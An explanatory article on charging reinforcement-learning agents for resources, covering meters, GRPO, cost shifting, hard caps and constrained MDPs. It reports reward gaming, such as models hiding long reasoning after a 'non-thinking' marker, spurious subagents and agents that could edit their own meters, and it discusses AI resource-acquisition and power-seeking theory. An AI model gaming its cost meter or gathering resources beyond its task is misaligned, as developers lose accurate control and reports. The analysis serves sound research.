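# Charging reinforcement-learning agents for resources: costs, hard budgets and whether agents learn frugality

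## Why agents are charged for what they use

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a developer scores what a system does and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies and universities use it to teach large language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and search for information. The score usually depends on whether the result is correct, but one correct result can take far more resources to reach than another. Some developers therefore subtract a price from the score for each unit of a resource the model uses, or set a budget, which is the amount it may use in one attempt or on average over many.

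### How the training works

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, based on what it has seen so far. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models in the usual way: the model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), based on the prompt and the text written so far. The reward is the score. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which the training program records and scores.

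Many current models write out their working before they answer, and the tokens they use for this are called reasoning tokens. An agent is a model that repeatedly acts in an environment and sees the result before acting again. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to an outside program such as a search engine or a code interpreter. One action can therefore use several resources at once. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) treats everything the model writes in a turn, including reasoning, as a single action. That action counts as one step, plus the number of tokens it contains and the number of tool calls the environment executes. A rule like this, which converts actions into counted resource use, is called a meter.

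Much of the work on budgets uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A training algorithm needs some yardstick for deciding whether a reward of, say, 0.6 is good or bad for the task at hand. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

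A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes tokens more likely in rollouts that score above the mean, which have a positive advantage, and less likely in rollouts that score below it. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question. To keep the updates small, a clipping rule limits how much any one update gains by changing a token's probability, and a penalty (the KL term) discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

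When the reward arrives only at the end, every token the model writes in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. The model does not write the text that tools return, so *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, masks that text out and updates the model only on its own reasoning, queries and final answer.

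### Why a reward for success leaves spending free

In an example group of four rollouts of one task, two solve it, one with 3 tool calls and the other with 30, and two fail. The table gives each rollout's advantage when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and when the developer also subtracts 0.01 per call.

| Rollout | Tool calls | Solved? | Reward for success alone | Advantage | Reward with a price | Advantage |
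|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.97 | +1.26 |
| B | 30 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.70 | +0.69 |
| C | 5 | No | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| D | 12 | No | 0 | −1 | −0.12 | −1.05 |

A and B score the same without a charge for resource use, so the update does not favour A, the more economical of the two. Adding the charge ranks A above B and still keeps both successes above both failures.

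If all four rollouts had solved the task, a reward for success alone would have taught the agent nothing, because every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group gives no gradient apart from the KL term, and its training program collects samples with non-zero advantages before it updates the model. The tasks excluded this way include those the agent always solves, where it could most safely learn to spend less.

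With a price, those tasks affect training again, sometimes more strongly than the designer intended. Suppose the group contains only A and B. At 0.01 per call, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.70, and their advantages are +1 and −1. At a hundredth of that price, the rewards are 0.9997 and 0.9970, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any difference between the two rewards to the same size. Lamb and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the advantages would be ±0.135 at the higher price and ±0.00135 at the lower.

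Plain GRPO is not quite neutral about length either. The original objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed rollout of 1,000. Lamb and colleagues note that these divisions can make failed rollouts longer, and Dr. GRPO removes both.

Other parts of a training set-up can charge for spending indirectly. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At 0.99, a success after 3 steps is worth 0.97 and a success after 30 steps is worth 0.74. Lamb and colleagues apply no discount, so in their experiments any pressure to finish early has to come from the budget and its penalties. Training programs also limit length, to 1,024 tokens in the *DeepSeekMath* run. With no discount or explicit charge,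 a thirtieth call that stays within the limit does not reduce the reward.

Telling an agent its budget works less well than penalizing it for overspending. Lamb and colleagues trained one comparison model with the budget stated in its prompt but rewarded it only for success. The models that lost reward for overspending were substantially better at staying within the budget and at solving tasks within it.

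### Expense and delay

The everyday reason for charging agents is that computation takes time and money. Liu and colleagues observe that models trained by reinforcement learning often produce needlessly long reasoning, which slows both training and use and takes up memory. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 5,176 tokens per answer over four mathematics benchmarks and got 51.1% of its first answers right. After they trained it with a limit on average length, it used 2,462 tokens and got 50.3% right. Cutting more than half the text lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, at least for a model of that size on problems of that kind.

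The waste also multiplies during training, because a developer who samples 64 rollouts per question pays for it in each one. Agents add tool fees and make users wait while the tools run.

Agents can solve harder tasks by thinking longer and acting more, so the goal of charging them is not to make them use as little as possible. Some products let users choose how much effort to buy. A developer who offers that choice wants a model that uses few resources on an easy request and many on a hard one, up to the user's limit.

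### The safety argument

A second reason comes from the theory of AI risk. More resources help with almost any goal, so an agent that isn't charged for them during training may learn to gather them even when its task doesn't need them. A more capable agent with that habit could take computing power, money or access that people had not meant it to have.

The premise goes back to Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that develops subgoals of getting computing power and money for books and tutors, because both would help it play better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*,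 modelled the claim mathematically, with an agent that seeks the best final state of a universe made up of separate regions and needs resources for some of its actions. In their model, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from a region the agent cares nothing about if those resources make up for the ones used in taking them and allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. The main qualification, which they make themselves, is that learned policies are rarely optimal,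 so a theorem about the best policy does not establish what training will produce.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, addressed that gap by considering decision-makers ranging from optimal to random. Philosophers have examined a different gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that a resource would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money is useful for nearly everything, but most people would not rob a bank, because they care about other things too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the idea that power serves most goals. But Tarsney also shows that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires some knowledge of what the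 agent wants, which limits the idea's predictive value.

The modest claim that agents take what is useful and free is enough reason for a developer to consider charging for tool calls, without relying on the catastrophic version. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that even an agent that cares about a region will take its resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. By analogy, a charge should change an agent's behavior only when it exceeds what the resource is worth to the agent.

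However, the link between tool calls and resource-gathering is weaker than it first appears. Tokens and calls are used up, while money and computing power can accumulate. Omohundro also listed a drive to use resources efficiently alongside the drive to acquire them, so the theory's ideal agent gathers a great deal and wastes little. An agent that makes 30 calls where 3 would do doesn't fit that description, and one that has learned to make 3 might still take every resource it could keep.

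One closer precedent is an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues that Thorstad recounts. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do the same, since any current model can explain why it would be a mistake. That reply is fair for keys and chests but less reassuring for resource use, because a model may be able to explain that 30 searches are wasteful and still make them if its reward in training never depended on the number of searches.

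### Four things the agent may have learned

Suppose a developer states a budget of 5 tool calls in every training prompt and penalises any excess. Average use falls from 30 calls to 4, and the agent solves as many tasks as before. The agent could have learned any of at least four different lessons that would explain the fall.

The agent may have learned general frugality, a tendency to use no more of any resource than the task needs, whether or not anyone counts it. It may have learned budget-following, where it adjusts its resource use to a stated budget as it would follow any other instruction, but doesn't try to save when the prompt gives no number. It may have learned meter-specific saving, where it uses less of only the resource that training counted, and perhaps more of something else. Or it may have learned a fixed habit of brevity, where it stops after about four calls regardless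 of what the task needs or the budget permits.

Outside the training conditions, these lessons lead to different behaviour:

| What the agent learned | The prompt states no budget | Reasoning tokens, which training did not count | A task that needs 20 calls, with a budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General frugality | Few calls | Only what the task needs | About 20 calls |
| Budget-following | Spends freely | Spends freely | Up to 50 calls |
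| Meter-specific saving | Few calls | Spends freely, perhaps more than before | About 20 calls, or fewer with more reasoning |
| Fixed habit of brevity | Few calls | Probably fewer, because attempts are short | Stops after about 4 calls and fails |

Agents with these four dispositions can look identical during training. GRPO compares rewards, which depend only on what happens in the rollouts. If every prompt states the same budget, every task needs about four calls and the meter counts only calls, the four agents can make the same calls and earn the same scores. The update then does not reinforce one disposition over another, and the developer cannot distinguish the agents by looking at charts of cost and success.

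Training conditions can rule out some of the ways an agent might limit its spending without being frugal in general. Lamb and colleagues draw the budget at random, independently of the task, and tell the agent the total and remaining amounts at every turn. An agent that always stops early loses reward in this setup, because it gives up on long tasks that a generous budget would have covered. But every prompt still states a budget, and each policy trains with only one resource metered. An agent that follows the number it sees and is careless with other resources can therefore do as well as one that is frugal in general.

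## What to count, and where spending goes when it is not counted

Before deciding how much to charge an agent, a developer has to decide what to count, which means choosing a meter. If c(s, a) is the amount of a resource that action a uses in situation s, a rollout of T actions uses

C = c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_T, a_T)

A charge on C only discourages use of the resource that c measures. Other resources stay free, so the agent can lower its charge either by doing less work or by cost shifting, which means using more of a resource that c does not measure.

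| Meter | What adds to the count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Everything the model writes, including its reasoning | Prompt tokens, text that tools return, tool fees |
| Tool calls | Each request to an outside program | Reasoning between calls, the size of each request and result |
| Turns | Each exchange with the environment | How much the agent writes, and how many calls it makes, within a turn |
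| Elapsed time | Seconds from request to answer | Work that runs in parallel, and its price |
| Money | Tokens and tool fees at current prices | Waiting time, and anything nobody bills for |
| Longest sequential chain | Steps on the slowest path through parallel work | Work on all the shorter branches |

### Tokens, calls and turns

Generated tokens are the easiest to count, because they all come from the model and the training program already records them. They make up most of the bill when a model solves mathematics problems without tools, but they can be a small part of it for an agent. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an evaluation of agents that explore software repositories, reports averages for an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model: 1,100 tokens of output, 14,200 of fresh input, 18,500 read from the provider's cache and 5,300 written to it. Output was under 3% of the tokens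 but would be a larger share of the bill, since providers usually charge more for it. If an output token cost five times as much as a fresh input token, a cache read a tenth as much and a cache write a quarter more, output would make up about a fifth of the token bill, and a price on generated tokens would not cover the rest.

Much of the input is the agent's own history. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025) points out that commercial services charge for all the earlier text again after every tool call, so the cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 prompt tokens over 10 turns. Over 30 turns it processes 465,000, more than eight times as many for three times the turns. Discounts for cached text lower the price of each token but don't change the pattern of growth.

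Counting tool calls captures some of this, because fewer calls usually mean a shorter history. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited search agents' tool calls rather than their tokens. Their reasons were that calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach, that earlier work had used the same unit, and that setting an accurate token budget in advance is often impractical for a task with many steps.

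Their own figures show that the number of calls can track cost only loosely. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web-search questions, they raised the limit from 30 uses of each tool to 100. The average number of calls rose 3%, from 15.1 to 15.6, while the average cost of a question rose 24%, from 8.0 to 9.9 cents. A few very long runs may explain the gap, since the cost of a run grows faster than its number of calls. Calls also return different amounts of text. In this experiment, a search returned titles and snippets, while opening a page returned its full text.

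Nor are all calls equally wasteful. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 rollouts by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools, and found that 83% contained a call the agent could have dropped or merged with another. The most common kind of waste was a call that returned nothing new, which a plain count charges correctly. Two rarer problems had a stronger association with wrong answers. Some agents repeated an earlier call, often in a loop that ran until the limit stopped them, and some came across a useful clue and never followed it up. Ye and colleagues therefore built a meter that charges for both:

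cost = (calls + repeated calls) / reference budget + share of the required evidence never found

The reference budget is an estimate of how many calls the task needs, which a separate model derives from a successful rollout before training starts. If a task has a reference budget of 4, an agent that makes 5 calls, one of them a repeat, and finds half the evidence has a cost of 6/4 + 1/2 = 2. An agent that makes no calls and finds nothing has a cost of 1, the same as one that finds everything in 4 calls.

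That last property matters because an agent can always minimise a plain count by not using its tools. Ye and colleagues also trained models with a rival method, OTC-PO, which compares each rollout with the shortest correct one in its group, so the standard gets stricter as the agent improves. Under OTC-PO, their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300. The two smaller models did not collapse, and none of the three did so under the more elaborate meter. But that meter needs a successful rollout of every training task and a model to judge what evidence each task requires. Training with it can also remove necessary calls. In the 9-billion-parameter model's low-effort setting, the judge model labelled 58% of the removed calls as repeats but 21% as necessary.

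Counting turns makes sense when each exchange with the environment is slow or risky. It also gives the agent a reason to batch its calls, since five searches in one turn count the same as one. Lamb and colleagues used prompts that included advice to batch actions.

### Time and money

Users notice elapsed time, but it is a noisy training signal because the same search may take one second or ten, depending on how busy the server is. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so a penalty on elapsed time would sometimes count against the better rollout because the server was slow. Counting sequential steps removes that noise but treats every step as equally long, which is inaccurate when one tool takes a hundred times as long as another. Lamb and colleagues leave variable resource use, such as latency and money, to future work.

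Money puts tokens and tools on a common scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate it as

cost = token cost + (calls to tool 1 × price of tool 1) + (calls to tool 2 × price of tool 2) + …

where the token cost uses the provider's separate rates for input, output and cached tokens. They apply this formula after the run to compare agents, and use numbers of calls for the limit itself.

### How a 40% saving becomes 14%

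Suppose a task costs 60 cents in tokens and 40 cents in tool calls, and the developer charges the agent only for tokens during training. After training, the token cost has fallen by 40%, to 36 cents, but the tool cost has risen by 25%, to 50 cents, because the agent now looks up facts that it used to work out. The developer can truthfully report a 40% saving on tokens, but the total cost has fallen by only 14%, from 100 cents to 86.

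The effect of the same percentage changes depends on the task's mix of costs. If tokens cost 40 cents and tools 60, the total after training would be 24 + 75 = 99 cents, a saving of 1%. If tokens made up less than about 38% of the original cost, training would increase the bill.

A reward that charges only for tokens also sets no sensible limit on how much the agent spends on searches to save tokens. If two rollouts both succeed, the one that spends ten cents more on searches and one cent less on tokens earns the higher reward. The agent has no reason to stop adding searches until they no longer save tokens or begin to cause failures.

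How much spending an agent can shift to an uncounted resource depends on whether that resource can replace the counted one. Reasoning and searching can often replace each other, because a model may be able to work out or remember a fact that it could also look up. Tool calls and prompt tokens tend to rise and fall together, because each call's result lengthens the text the model reads next. Ye and colleagues found that token use fell along with calls, although their meter counted only calls and evidence. A developer who counts calls may therefore reduce token use too, but should measure it before claiming a reduction.

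### Rewarding a label and getting long reasoning

Spending can also shift within a single resource if the meter doesn't count part of it. Hybrid reasoning models, which can either reason at length before answering or go straight to a solution, provide a well-documented example. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models with a method called AutoThink. The models normally write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then give the solution. A response that starts with the closing marker counts as "non-thinking".

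AutoThink's basic reward for a correct answer was 2 without thinking and 1 with it. For a wrong answer, it was −1 without thinking and 0 with it. This was meant to make the model skip reasoning on easy problems, where the risk of a wrong answer was low. During its first stage, the method adjusted these values to stop the model from always using the same mode. But the extra point for a correct non-thinking answer depended on where the marker closing the reasoning section appeared, not on how much the model wrote after it. A model could close that section at once, reason at length in the solution and still get the higher reward.

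Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, measured how often this happened and how much text it involved. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, AutoThink's first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens in non-thinking mode, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 it averaged in thinking mode. The gap was wider on some other benchmarks, such as Minerva, where the averages were 1,893 and 4,212. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their models can place reasoning after the closing marker. Their third stage added a reward that depended on length, and the non-thinking average on AIME fell to 4,537.

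An earlier method called AdaptThink applied the same length limit to non-thinking answers for every question. Gan and colleagues explain that a single limit works poorly because even a long deliberation about a simple sum can be shorter than a direct solution to a competition problem. A limit low enough to penalise the deliberation would therefore penalise the direct solution too.

Thinking-Based Non-Thinking sets a separate length limit on non-thinking answers for each question. The training program samples several responses and, in those that use thinking mode, measures only the part after the reasoning ends, where the model normally writes out its solution without further exploration. The limit is twice the average length of those solutions, or 1,000 tokens if the sample contains no thinking responses. If three solutions run to 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the average is 500 and the limit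 is 1,000. A correct non-thinking answer of 900 tokens then gets a reward of 2, and any non-thinking answer of 3,000 tokens gets −2, whether it is right or wrong.

With this rule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 54% fewer tokens per response over five mathematics benchmarks (5,893, down from 12,736), while its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Gan and colleagues also trained a version without the limit and checked its non-thinking answers for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suggest that a model is still reasoning. The rate rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 94.2% at step 500, compared with 5.1% at step 500 for the model trained with the limit. That model could still reason without using those words, but its non-thinking answers averaged 837 tokens, so much hidden reasoning is unlikely.

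The comparison is good evidence that the limit prevented the shift, but weaker evidence that the limit produced the overall saving. On AIME 2024 the trained model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its responses, yet its average length fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537. Nearly all of that reduction must have come from shorter responses in thinking mode, where the reward did not penalize length. Training capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, which may account for much of the change.

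### Counting work that happens in parallel

An agent that can create other agents has one more place to put its work. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, trained a main agent to divide a task among subagents that run at the same time. Only the main agent learned from the training, and the subagents stayed fixed. Because the purpose was to finish sooner, the team limited "critical steps", the number of steps on the slowest path through the work:

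critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent in that stage)

The second term is zero in a stage with no subagents. The invented task below has one stage, in which the main agent uses one step to start its subagents.

| Division of the work | Steps taken by each subagent | Critical steps | Total steps | Total ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 4, 5, 10 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 |
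| Balanced | 6, 6, 7 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Balanced, with one subagent's work duplicated | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 8 | 27 | 3.4 |

Dividing the work more evenly, as the Kimi Team wanted, reduces the critical steps from 11 to 8. They note that creating extra subagents brings little benefit under this meter unless it shortens the longest branch. But it doesn't raise the count either. The duplicate in the last row adds 7 steps of computation and leaves the critical steps unchanged.

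The team guarded against needless subagents through the reward, which had three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subagents that finish their subtasks)

The team included the reward for creating subagents because main agents tended to do everything themselves, a failure it calls serial collapse. On its own, that reward could lead to "spurious parallelism", where the main agent creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. Rewarding finished subtasks discouraged this empty delegation. The team then gradually reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the main agent earned nothing just for creating subagents.

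Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes the two extra terms as temporary scaffolding that helps get the agent to try delegation but does harm if it stays. The Kimi Team did not publish the schedule for removing them, and Zhang found that developers set the weights in such mixed rewards by hand. A subagent that completes a pointless subtask still counts as finished, and once the extra terms are gone, neither the reward nor the count of critical steps charges for it. In broad searches the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures show gains in speed and quality but do not measure total computation.

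*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks both quantities. It divides total steps by critical steps to get a "speedup". The paper warns that redundant subagents can inflate this ratio, as in the last row of the table, so it also reports total tokens. The training method does not charge agents for resources. It rewards correct final answers and uses a separate model to judge whether each subagent's report was helpful, so that a useful report does not lose credit when the team fails. On a web-search benchmark, this method cut critical steps per question from 323 to 244 (24.5%) and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 73.5%, compared with training that gave every agent the same credit.

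Multiplying the average critical steps by the average speedup gives a rough estimate of total work, which was 7% lower under the new method (about 418 steps) than under shared credit (about 449). Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from doing more work in parallel. This result would be much less valuable to a developer who pays for computation than to a user waiting for an answer.

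### Choosing among the remedies

The simplest remedy is to count the total. For tokens, this includes the prompt, retrieved text and everything the subagents read and write. The duplicated work in the table would then add 7 steps to the count, and AutoThink's hidden reasoning would count the same as reasoning in the usual place. However, counting the total does not reward speed, so an agent has no reason to run its work in parallel. It can also penalise an agent for opening a page whose length it could not have known. A total also covers only one kind of resource, so a full count of tokens in the 100-cent example would still omit the tool fees.

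Adding up all resources in money corrects that omission, because the agent would gain from replacing reasoning with searches only when doing so lowered the total bill. But its habits would depend on the prices used in training. If searches later became much more expensive, an agent that relied on them would be slow to adapt unless prices had varied during training. Some resources have no obvious price, such as a user's time or the capacity of a free website handling thousands of automated requests. A developer can guess at prices for these, but the agent's behaviour will then depend on the guesses.

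Setting a separate limit for each resource avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave each tool its own allowance, so an agent could not make up for a shortage of page visits with extra searches. But their runs stopped as soon as either allowance ran out, even if most of the other remained. Each limit is also another number to choose, and a limit that the agent never approaches has no effect on what it learns. This approach has been tried less in training. Lamb and colleagues, whose agents each managed one resource, leave joint budgets for tokens, calls and steps to future work.

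For most tool-using agents, money is a sensible main measure of resource use, with a separate limit on time or critical steps if users are waiting. The developer has to keep the count and the limit where the agent cannot change them, because otherwise the agent could comply by editing them instead of using less. The developer should also log the use of uncharged resources, since a rise in one is the most direct sign that the agent is using it in place of resources it is charged for.

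## Prices, average limits and hard caps as training objectives

Once a developer has chosen a meter, every rollout has a cost C, and there are four common ways to make an agent take account of it. A fixed price subtracts a set amount of reward for each unit used. An average limit bounds the expected cost over many tasks. A bound on the probability of exceeding the budget allows only a small share of rollouts to do so. Under a hard cap, the program stops the agent before any rollout exceeds the budget. These methods differ in more than strictness, and they lead to different behaviour even when the agent has only one decision to make.

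Suppose an agent has two methods for a task. The cheap method costs 2 units and succeeds 60% of the time, and the expensive one costs 10 units and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent picks one at the start and cannot switch or retry. The budget is 6, and an expensive attempt that the program stops at 6 units produces no answer. If the agent uses the expensive method on a share p of its tasks, then

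success rate = 0.6 + 0.3p

average cost = 2 + 8p

In the table, R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, E is an average over tasks and the agent's random choices, and P is a probability.

| Objective | Maximise | Best behaviour | Success | Average cost | Rollouts over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.03 | E[R] − 0.03 E[C] | Always expensive | 90% | 10 | 100% |
| Fixed price of 0.05 | E[R] − 0.05 E[C] | Always cheap | 60% | 2 | 0% |
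| Average limit | E[R], with E[C] ≤ 6 | Each method half the time | 75% | 6 | 50% |
| Bound on overspending | E[R], with P(C > 6) ≤ 0.1 | Expensive on 10% of tasks | 63% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Hard cap | E[R], with C ≤ 6 in every rollout | Always cheap | 60% | 2 | 0% |

An average limit suits a developer who pays one bill for thousands of tasks. It doesn't suit someone who has authorised 6 units for a single task, because half the time the agent will use 10. Lamb and colleagues object to expected-cost limits because an agent can meet them on average while frequently exceeding the limit on individual requests. An average limit does restrict very large costs. If the average is 6, at most 10% of rollouts can use 60 units or more, since a larger share would push the average above 6. But to guarantee by the same reasoning that no more than 1% of rollouts use over 6 units, a developer would have to set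 the average at 0.06, far below the 2 units that even the cheap method uses.

A bound on the probability of overspending applies to individual requests, but it doesn't distinguish a rollout that spends 7 from one that spends 700. A hard cap prevents both, but the success rate is 15 percentage points lower than with the average limit. The cap also makes it harder to judge whether the agent has learned to plan for the limit, because the program stops every rollout at the budget and so all of them comply either way.

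### The constrained MDP

The standard mathematical setting for an average limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, whose theory Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, helped to establish in the 1990s. An ordinary MDP has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained MDP adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

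maximise E[R] subject to E[C₁] ≤ d₁, …, E[C_m] ≤ d_m

When the states and actions are few and the probabilities are known, this is a linear program, the kind of problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums. The unknowns, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets them out, are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The example has only two unknowns, the shares of tasks that go to each method:

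maximise 0.6 x_cheap + 0.9 x_expensive

subject to 2 x_cheap + 10 x_expensive ≤ 6 and x_cheap + x_expensive = 1

In the solution, each frequency is one half. Larger problems need further equations to make the frequencies consistent with how the environment moves from state to state.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not. In the example, the best non-randomising policy within the average limit always uses the cheap method, which gives up 15 points of success. However, an agent needs only a little randomising. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single limit, the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

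The best behaviour on one task can also depend on what the other tasks are. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on this theory, gives a two-state problem in which the best probability of an action changes with how often the agent starts in each state. Suppose half the tasks in the example are trivial and the cheap method always solves them. The agent can then use the expensive method on every hard task and still average 6. If the developer later deploys it on hard tasks alone, the average will be 10. An agent that meets an average limit in training may therefore exceed it on a different mix of tasks.

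### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the limit into a charge. The Lagrangian subtracts a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for every unit by which the average cost exceeds the limit d:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

For the example this is

L = 0.6 + 0.3p − λ(2 + 8p − 6) = 0.6 + 4λ + (0.3 − 8λ)p

If λ is below 0.3/8 = 0.0375, L rises with p, so the agent maximizes L by always using the expensive method, which gives L = 0.9 − 4λ. If λ is above 0.0375, the agent maximizes L by always using the cheap method, which gives L = 0.6 + 4λ. The maximum L is lowest at λ = 0.0375, where it equals 0.75, which is also the highest success rate the agent can reach within the limit.

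The two numbers are equal in any constrained MDP that meets certain conditions, which are usually mild. One common condition is that some policy stays strictly below the limit, as the method that uses less of the resource does here. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) establishes the same equality for agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment, such as one that sees only what its tools return.

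At the optimum, the multiplier λ equals the gain in success rate from one more unit of budget. If the developer raises the limit from 6 to 7, the agent can raise p from 0.5 to 0.625, and its success rate goes from 75% to 78.75%. That gain is 0.0375, which is the value of λ. Once the limit is above 10, more budget doesn't raise the success rate, so λ is zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general rule, called complementary slackness, that either the multiplier is zero or the policy meets the limit exactly.

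### Why the right price is not enough

A developer who knew the multiplier would still need the limit. At a price of 0.0375 per unit, the cheap method is worth 0.6 − 0.075 = 0.525 and the expensive one 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.525, so every mixture of the two earns the same reward. That includes always using the expensive method, which exceeds the limit, and always using the cheap one, which leaves part of it unused. At any other price, the agent strictly prefers one of these extremes.

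The 2020 blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same average result, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can respond. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a multi-step example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. With nearly any fixed weights on the three regions, the best policy neglects at least one of the first two; the only exception is equal weights, under which every policy ties.

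This problem is less severe when tasks differ and the agent can tell them apart. Suppose the expensive method always has a 90% chance of success, while the cheap one's chance ranges evenly from 30% on the hardest tasks to 90% on the easiest. At a price of 0.0375, the agent uses the expensive method only where it adds more than 30 percentage points, which is on the harder half of tasks. Its average cost is 6 and it succeeds 82.5% of the time. A slightly wrong price no longer makes it use the same method for every task. At 0.03, it uses the expensive method on 60% of tasks, at an average cost of 6.8. The theorem about randomising in at most one state supports this, since a tie that affects one kind of task among thousands barely changes the average.

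For training language models, the stronger objection to a fixed price is that nobody knows the right one in advance. Experiments with simulated robots show how much the choice can matter. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and charged it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient, or price, of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a price of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep robots' average torque, the turning force of their motors, below 25%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a price of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, while a price of 0.1 cut it to 13.9% but reduced the reward to about zero. On a swimming robot, the same price of 0.1 left torque at 32.8%, still over the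 limit.

### Letting the price adjust

Instead of guessing, a training program can search for the price as it trains. It alternates between two updates:

1. With λ held fixed, update the policy to earn more of the reward R − λC.
2. Change the price to λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)), where η is a step size.

The price rises while the agent overspends and falls while it underspends. This is often called a primal-dual method. The limit d affects only the price update. In GRPO, subtracting λ(C − d) from the reward instead of λC would change nothing, because λd is the same for every rollout in the group and subtracting the group mean removes it. Liu and colleagues used a version of these updates to limit the average length of a language model's answers.

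Suppose η is 0.005 and the agent always switches to whichever method is best at the current price:

| Round | Price | Method | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Expensive | 10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | Expensive | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | Cheap | 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | Expensive | 10 | 0.04 |

From here the price alternates between 0.02 and 0.04 forever. Averaged over rounds, the agent approaches a cost of 6 and a success rate of 75%, which is the right answer. But a developer who stops training after any round gets an agent that always uses one method. With a smaller step size, the price swings less, but the agent still switches between the same two extremes.

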